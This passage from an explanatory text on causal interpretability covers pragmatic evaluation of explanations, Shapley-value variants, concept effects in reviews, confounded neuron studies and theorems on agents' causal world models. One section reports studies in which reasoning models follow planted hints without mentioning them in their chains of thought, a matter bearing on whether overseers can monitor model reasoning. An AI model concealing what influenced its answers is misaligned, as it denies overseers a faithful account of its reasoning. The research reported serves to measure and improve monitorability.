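Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) take what they call a pragmatic view. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge an interpretability method by how well it does on those tasks. If two explanations are equally useful, it may not matter which is correct. Méloux and colleagues also consider this view reasonable, provided that researchers state what they want the explanation for.

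Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real task. For example, probes that use sparse autoencoder features have failed on data unlike their training data. An explanation can succeed on the test task for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. To rule this out, researchers must eliminate at least some rival explanations.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because researchers need to rule out only the rival explanations that would lead them to act differently. In the network that adds three numbers in one step, both explanations predict every total correctly, so someone who only wants to predict totals can use either. But anyone who plans to disable the name movers in GPT-2 needs an explanation that includes the backup heads.

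Joshi and colleagues propose matching the strength of the evidence to the task. A developer who only wants to flag French texts could use any of the many directions in activation space that separate French from English. Removing a model's French without harming its Spanish would require a direction that represents French alone, and a direction's accuracy at telling French from English would not show whether it does.

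## When does a question about the model need causal knowledge of the data?

If we write an input, change one part of it and run the model again, we can study the effect of that change without knowing anything about where such inputs usually come from. We need some of that knowledge to divide a prediction among correlated inputs, change a concept that has no input field of its own, or use prompts we collected rather than wrote.

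### Hints that the experimenter writes

Developers hope to monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour. Monitoring works best if the chain of thought mentions whatever influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether it does in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice exam questions with and without a hint. One kind of hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another was an answer key in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

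The researchers could measure the hints' influence because they decided which questions included a hint. In ordinary conversations, people may suggest answers mostly to questions they find easy, so a model that agreed with them might have reached the same answer without the suggestion.

A single switched answer could still be due to chance. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reduces this problem by using mathematics questions that each model got wrong in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so a model was unlikely to guess them. If it answered correctly after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

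METR also made some clues harder, for example by replacing the answer with a calculation. A model that can't do the calculation in a single forward pass has to write some of it down. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which a model could not meet just by showing its steps. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, so the result may not apply to clues that models use spontaneously.

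Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions they could usually answer correctly. They allowed for chance by calculating

unfaithfulness = share of hinted runs that follow the hint without mentioning it − share of unhinted runs that give the same answer

For simple hints, this ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. It was close to zero for most models when the hint required a calculation. Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models failed to work out the harder hints, or worked them out but used them less often when they had to write out the reasoning.

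How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on how it is tested. Young ran twelve open-weight models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases by one grading method and 82.6 per cent by another. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Anthropic had found. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, his grading criteria and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

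It also matters whether we read the model's chain of thought or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that in 55.4 per cent of cases where a model followed a hint, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer, and that in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can omit a hint in the prompt and still be part of how the model reached its answer. They tested this with mediation analysis, treating the chain of thought as the mediator. To measure the hint's indirect effect, they left it out of the prompt but gave the model the reasoning it had written with the hint, and recorded how much this changed the probability of the hinted answer.

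The indirect effect of the professor hint was reliably different from zero in all three smaller models, even though the chains of thought were selected because they did not seem to mention the hint. The reasoning carried part of the hint's influence, sometimes by making the other answers less likely.

This is a good argument against calling such reasoning an afterthought. However, Zaman and Srivastava used an unreliable language model to detect mentions, with 36 per cent precision and 31 per cent recall, so some of the selected chains may have mentioned the hint. And someone who wants to know whether the professor influenced the answer still won't learn it from a chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor.

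### Dividing a prediction among correlated inputs

We may want to know how much each field contributed to a prediction, rather than the effect of changing one field. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, are a popular way to divide the credit. We start with no fields, add them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected prediction. A field's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders.

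To do this, we have to choose values for the features we haven't added yet. The *interventional* version draws them from the whole population, and the *observational* version draws them only from cases with the same values for the features already added.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

where x₁ is income and x₂ is years of education. The model receives both but ignores education. Both features follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. We want to explain the score of an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Her score is 1 and the average is 0, so there is 1 point to divide.

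| Features added | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Education | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when we have added education but not income. The interventional version then fills in income from the whole population, whose average is 0. The observational version uses people with the applicant's level of education, whose average income is 0.8. There are two possible orders, so each Shapley value is an average of two contributions:

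| | Income added first | Education added first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, interventional | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education, interventional | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, observational | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Education, observational | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional version because a feature that the model ignores should get no credit. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers we enter into the algorithm. We can enter any level of education without changing the applicant's income, however closely the two are related in life, so the only causal knowledge we need is that the inputs cause the output.

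The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, proposed the observational version but used the interventional one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version should have been the goal.

Aas and colleagues took the opposite view in 2019 and developed better ways to estimate the observational version for correlated features. They objected that the interventional version evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. In the bank example, it draws an education of −1 or lower about 16 per cent of the time, whatever the applicant's income. Among people with an income of 1, education averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so only about one in 740 has an education that low. These inputs do no harm if the model ignores education, but a neural network may have been trained on almost no such people, and its scores for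 them could be arbitrary. Setting activations inside a network to values that no input produces causes the same problem.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which kind of explanation to use depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know why a bank's model rejected them needs an explanation that is true to the model. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease may care little about the particular model and want an explanation that is true to the data.

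They tested the first case with a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they took the features with the highest Shapley values and set them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly

weight × (feature − average)

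which is how much the model's raw score changes when we set the feature to its average. The experiment illustrates what the interventional version measures, but it isn't independent evidence in its favour.

In the second case, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They trained a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes that the model didn't use. The interventional ranking improved when they trained a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

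Neither version uses a causal graph of the world. The observational version needs to know how features vary together, but not why. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third version that does include the causal relations between features, by filling in the missing ones as they would be after an intervention on the others. In the bank example, we would replace the 0.8 in the first table with the average income after do(education = 1):

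| Why income and education are correlated | Average income after do(education = 1) | Credit for income | Credit for education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education raises income | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Income pays for education | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Family wealth raises both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model and the data are the same in all three rows, so to choose between the rows we need to know why people with more education earn more, which is a question about the data-generating process. An applicant might reasonably ask it, because she can't change the number in the education field but could go back to college.

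Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, extend this point to other ways of assigning credit to inputs. They classify methods by five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference input to compare with
- which path to take from the reference to the actual input
- how to vary the input around its actual value
- what quantity to preserve when passing credit back through a network

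They conclude that every method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report their choices. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Sarpong and Commey also write that most such methods measure associations and become causal only under assumptions about the data-generating process. This is largely compatible with the work of Janzing and colleagues, who needed no such assumptions, because the need for them depends on what we intervene on. Predicting the bank's score after the applicant gets more education requires knowledge of the world, but changing the number in the education field does not.

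### Concepts in a text

A restaurant review has no separate field for the quality of service that we could edit. To find out how service affects a classifier that predicts the reviewer's star rating, we need a second review that differs only in its account of the service. It isn't obvious how to write one for "We left hungry because the waiter never came back". If the waiter had come back, the diners would presumably have eaten, and might have commented on the food.

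Comparing reviews that praise the service with reviews that criticise it doesn't solve the problem, because restaurants with good service often have good food too. Suppose a classifier adds 0.5 stars if a review praises the service and 2 stars if it praises the food. If 80 per cent of reviews with good service also praise the food, compared with 30 per cent of those with bad service, the average ratings differ by

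0.5 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.5 stars

Only 0.5 of this is the effect of the comments about service. The rest is confounding, even though the question is about the classifier and we can run it as often as we like.

CausaLM, which Feder, Oved and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes the model's representation of the text instead of rewriting it. They trained a second version of BERT so that the concept of interest is hard to predict from its activations but a possible confounder is still easy to predict. For the reviews, the second version would lose information about service but keep information about food. They estimated the concept's effect as the average difference between the predictions of classifiers that use the original and altered versions.

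To decide what to keep, researchers need a causal graph that includes the other concepts. If they leave out food, the training may remove information about food along with information about service, because each helps predict the other. Feder, Oved and colleagues checked their estimates on sentences built from templates, where swapping a name or pronoun changes a person's apparent gender or race. The estimates came close to the measured effects of these swaps. Such sentences are a favourable test because it is clear what should change and what should stay the same.

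CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published in 2022, applies a similar check to more natural text. It starts with about 2,300 restaurant reviews. Crowd workers rewrote each review to change what it said about the food, service, ambience or noise, leaving the other aspects as they were. Other workers labelled the results, and the full dataset has about 15,000 texts. For each pair of reviews, anyone with a classifier can calculate

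effect of the edit = prediction(edited review) − prediction(original review)

An explanation method has to estimate this difference without seeing the edited review, and it is scored on how far its estimate is from the actual difference. Abraham and colleagues compared several methods, including CausaLM, and found that simple baselines were hard to beat. So CausaLM's success with templates did not show that it would work as well on ordinary reviews.

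With CEBaB, we can observe the classifier's output for both versions of a review, but not what the same diner would have written after better service. Crowd workers had to imagine that review, and they were told to keep opinions of the food the same. If good service makes people enjoy their food more, CEBaB leaves out that part of the effect.

Later methods make more use of rewritten texts. In 2022, Wu and colleagues trained a "causal proxy model" to imitate a classifier on both original and edited reviews, so that researchers could change a concept by intervening on the proxy's activations. It did better on CEBaB than earlier methods. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the texts, which gave good estimates. They also developed a method that needs less computation, which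 looks for existing texts similar enough to serve as the edited version.

The editing takes much less work with a language model, but someone still has to specify what should stay fixed. Gat and colleagues instructed the language model to change one concept and leave the confounding concepts alone, so they had to know which concepts were confounders.

### Prompts collected from the world

Confounding can also affect claims about a network's neurons. Suppose researchers collect real conversations to find the neurons responsible for toxic replies. In their data, 80 per cent of the toxic conversations are about politics, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A neuron whose activation is 1 for politics and 0 for anything else will average 0.8 on the toxic conversations and 0.2 on the rest. Within each topic, its activation is the same whether or not the conversation is toxic, but the difference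 in averages makes it look like a toxicity neuron.

Activation patching doesn't necessarily correct this mistake. If we copy the neuron's activation from a toxic conversation about politics into a polite one about cooking, the reply may turn to politics and become more hostile as a result. The neuron does have this effect, but we can't conclude that it represents toxicity, because the two conversations also differed in topic.

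In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi and colleagues (2024) point out that methods for finding the neurons behind harmful behaviour had ignored confounders such as topic. They developed a mediation analysis that controls for the conversation's topic, much as we adjusted for severity in the invented hospital. Toxicity appeared less localised after this adjustment in experiments with two large language models. Someone who relied on the unadjusted results might therefore expect switching off a few neurons to reduce toxicity more than it would.

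Controlling for topic removes only confounding by topic. Toxic conversations may also be longer or contain more slang, and researchers can adjust for these differences only if they think to record them. Matched prompts, such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", need no such adjustment, but results from them may not apply to the conversations people actually have with a model. To study those conversations, researchers have to find out how else the toxic ones differ from the rest.

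## What can a model's internal causes tell us about causes in the world?

Even if raising an input raises a model's output, raising the corresponding quantity in the world may do nothing. Training adjusts a model to reduce its prediction errors. A side effect, or a stand-in for something unmeasured, can reduce those errors as well as a cause can. The asthma field in the pneumonia model was an example, but nobody could measure asthma's true effect in that case. In a simulation, we can compare a feature's effect on the prediction with its true effect, because the programmers chose the true effects.

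### Customers who report bugs

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription company. They trained a model to predict from eight features whether each customer would renew, then used SHAP, a software package that computes Shapley values, to see how each feature affected the prediction. Reporting more bugs raised a customer's predicted chance of renewing, and a bigger discount lowered it.

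The simulation's code contains the true equation:

log odds of renewal = 7 × (0.18 × need + 0.05 × discount − 0.0025 × bugs faced + 0 × ad spend + …)

Need is how much the customer needs the product. Neither need nor the number of bugs faced is among the model's inputs. Customers who need the product more use it more, run into more bugs and report a larger share of them. Persuading customers to report more bugs would not affect renewals, because bug reports don't appear in the equation. Adding bugs to the product would reduce renewals. Bug reports improve the predictions only because they are a sign of need.

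Discounts are misleading for a similar reason, since the simulated sales staff give bigger discounts to customers with less need. The largest possible discount, 50 per cent, adds 7 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.175 to the log odds of renewal, while one standard deviation of need adds about 1.26, so the difference in need easily hides the benefit of the discount.

| Feature | Effect on the prediction | True effect on renewal | Source of any error |
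|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive | None, because it is unrelated to the other features |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Need raises both reports and renewals |
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive | Staff offer discounts to customers with little need |
| Ad spend | Positive | None | The company spends more on frequent users and after upgrades |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | The model credits part of the effect to other interactions |

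We can correct some of these errors if we know the causal graph. The data include both confounders of ad spend, so Dillon and colleagues adjusted for them with double machine learning, one of the methods from the Facebook study. They correctly found no evidence of an effect. Each sales call adds 0.005 to the sum in brackets directly, 0.015 through an extra interaction and about 0.018 by increasing need. A model that holds interactions fixed leaves out the 0.015, so they retrained the model without the interactions feature.

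Double machine learning wrongly estimated that discounts had a large negative effect, because it could not adjust for need. To find the true effect, the company would have to offer discounts at random or find a case where they happened to be given out roughly at random.

When the causal graph is unknown, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to adjust for a feature than to leave it out. This advice fails if the feature is a common effect of the two variables we are studying.

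### Partial dependence and adjustment

A *partial dependence plot* shows a model's average output as we set one feature to each of its possible values. To calculate a point on the plot, we set the feature to x in all n records, leave the other fields alone and average the predictions:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(x, cᵢ)

Here g is the model and cᵢ stands for the other fields in record i. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal interpretations of black-box models*, point out that this is the same formula as the adjustment for confounders:

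E(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ꜀ E(Y | x, c) × P(c)

The two agree if the model's prediction g(x, c) equals the true average outcome E(Y | x, c).

In the invented hospital, a perfect predictor would reproduce the death rates in the records, so its plot would show the adjusted death rates of 17.5 per cent with treatment and 25 per cent without.

But the same records would also fit a hospital where the treatment itself made patients severely ill and raised the death rate. The plot there would look the same and wrongly show a benefit. Whether the plot shows a real effect therefore depends on two conditions about the hospital:

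- The feature must not affect any of the other inputs.
- The other inputs must block every *back-door path*, which is a chain of arrows, in whatever directions, that connects the feature to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the feature.

The first condition fails if treatment changes the recorded severity. The second fails if doctors also considered something nobody wrote down. The model must also predict accurately for the combinations of values we create, which is doubtful if the data contain few such cases.

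Zhao and Hastie applied the method to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In three kinds of model, pollution hardly affected prices until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices dropped. To interpret this result causally, the researchers assumed that pollution affects none of the other inputs and that those inputs block every back-door path. They thought the first assumption quite reasonable, but it is open to question because dirty air may drive richer people away, which would change one of the inputs, the percentage of lower-class residents. The researchers left open whether the drop was causal.

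Checking the two conditions for every feature would require knowing most of the causal graph. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition that covers all the features at once. If the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects, then changing one input while holding the others fixed gives the effect of doing the same in the world. We don't need to know how the inputs affect one another. The subscription data fail this condition because they omit need, and the pneumonia data because they omit care. Even when the condition holds, the result leaves out indirect effects, so for a sales call it would be the 0.005 and not the full 0.038.

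To include indirect effects, we need to know how the inputs are related. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of a weather presenter who always repeats a computer's forecast. The two forecasts are identical in the data, so we can credit the computer only because we know the presenter is copying it.

### Predicting real effects from a table

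Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, skip the step of explaining a predictive model. They trained a neural network to take a table of data and estimate how much each feature affects the outcome in the world. For each feature Xᵢ, the target is

effect = [E(Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)) − E(Y | do(Xᵢ = −1))] / standard deviation of Y

where +1 and −1 mean one standard deviation above and below the feature's average. The training tables came from simulated structural causal models of eleven kinds, so the researchers could calculate the correct answers.

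The causal hierarchy theorem applies to FADO too. When several causal models fit a table equally well, the best FADO can do is average their effects, weighted by how common each model was in training. Suppose a feature and an outcome have a correlation of 0.8. If the feature causes the outcome and nothing confounds them, the effect is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the outcome causes the feature, the effect is 0. If nothing in the table distinguishes these cases and both were equally common in training, the best estimate would be their average, 0.8, which is wrong in both cases.

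On new simulated tables, FADO's estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the kind of simulation, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. The comparison favours FADO because it had trained on similar simulations and SHAP measures something else. FADO did worst when the data could not reveal the direction of causation (0.79) or when there were hidden confounders (0.83).

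Flaxman and colleagues also used data from a real experiment in which a retailer chose at random which customers got a marketing e-mail. They added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome, whether the customer visited the website. Editing that column could not cause a visit, so its estimated effect should have been zero. But SHAP ranked it as the most important feature, and FADO gave it a large effect of 1.03. FADO's estimate for the e-mail was −0.01, so it missed the effect the experiment found.

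Across 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because randomisation had already removed confounding, so subtracting one group's average from the other's would also give the right answer. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features but say it does not give accurate effect sizes.

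### What an adaptable agent must have learned

A model could predict well without containing any correct causal knowledge. But Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must contain some if it also makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment. We could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from such an agent's decisions.

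The proof relies on finding the point at which a change in the environment alters the agent's decision. Here is a simplified example. A forecaster bets on whether a patient will recover, and wins if the bet is right. We announce that a fraction p of patients will have to take a drug and that the rest will certainly not recover. If the drug gives an 80 per cent chance of recovery, a patient's overall chance is 0.8p, so the forecaster should bet on recovery only when p is above 0.625. We don't know the 80 per cent, but we can vary p and watch for the switch:

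P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

If there was confounding, a forecaster who knew only the recovery rate among people who chose the drug would switch at the wrong point. A forecaster who switched at 0.65 would lose little, and we would infer 77 per cent instead of 80. In general, the reconstructed model becomes more accurate as the agent's decisions get closer to the best possible ones, though weak causal links may be missing from the model.

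The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet its assumptions:

- The agent makes good decisions after every change of a certain kind, such as fixing or shifting any variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of these changes. This includes variables that the agent can't observe.
- At least some changes to the environment alter the best decision.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its success, apart from the decision itself. A forecaster's bet satisfies this, but a doctor's choice of treatment does not. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction.

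We may tell the agent what has changed, as we did with the forecaster. The reconstruction covers only variables that affect how well the agent does.

These requirements are demanding, and good predictions on familiar data don't show that a model meets them. The pneumonia model would have failed if hospitals had stopped sending patients with asthma to intensive care. Richens and Everitt also stress that no agent can learn causal relations that its training data can't determine, so no agent trained on such data can adapt in the required way. For example, no model could learn to choose the right treatment reliably from the invented hospital's records alone.

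Some trained models represent the process behind their data. Richens and Everitt cite a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations represented the state of the board, and when researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the new position, even for positions unlike those in training. Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas medical records leave out much of what determines a patient's outcome.

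### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue many goals in an unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe all of them, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

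If we offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, its first action reveals which one it is more likely to achieve. By asking many such questions, we can estimate the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state, with

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 50 steps, and at most 0.03 for 500 steps. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned these probabilities.

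The agent must know what its actions do, but it may not know how the parts of the environment affect each other. For example, it could learn that opening a valve raises both the pressure in a tank and the reading on a gauge, and use the valve to achieve any goal involving either one. Unless someone might force the needle, it would not need to know that the pressure moves the gauge. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

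In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which rarely do well at everything. But the guarantee does not cover current AI agents, because they work in settings that change over time and that they observe only partly. The theorem also shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

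### Hypotheses from inside a model

Both theorems reconstruct the world from an agent's decisions, but researchers who examine the inside of a predictive model have no such guarantee. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman argues that their work can still be useful to science because new techniques can extract structural equations from a neural network. He regards these equations as candidate explanations. They often mishandle confounders and common effects, and they may be wrong, since an accurate predictor can violate physical laws such as the conservation of energy.

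In one method he describes, researchers look for causes in the weights of small networks. They train networks to predict each variable from all the others, then multiply the weights along every path from an input to an output. If every product is zero, they take this as evidence that the input variable does not directly cause the output variable. Otherwise they consider an arrow between them, and then search for the graph without loops that best fits the data. The first step alone would suggest an arrow from bug reports to renewals.

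Another method trains a separate network for each possible causal graph and picks the graph whose network generates the most realistic data. In one test where the true graph was known, it found a true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. It also included the same false arrow in 95 runs, so repeating the analysis would have made researchers more confident in the mistake. Buijsman considers interventions in the world the only sure way to identify causes. To test the false arrow, researchers would have to change the variable it starts from in the real system and see whether the variable it points to changes.
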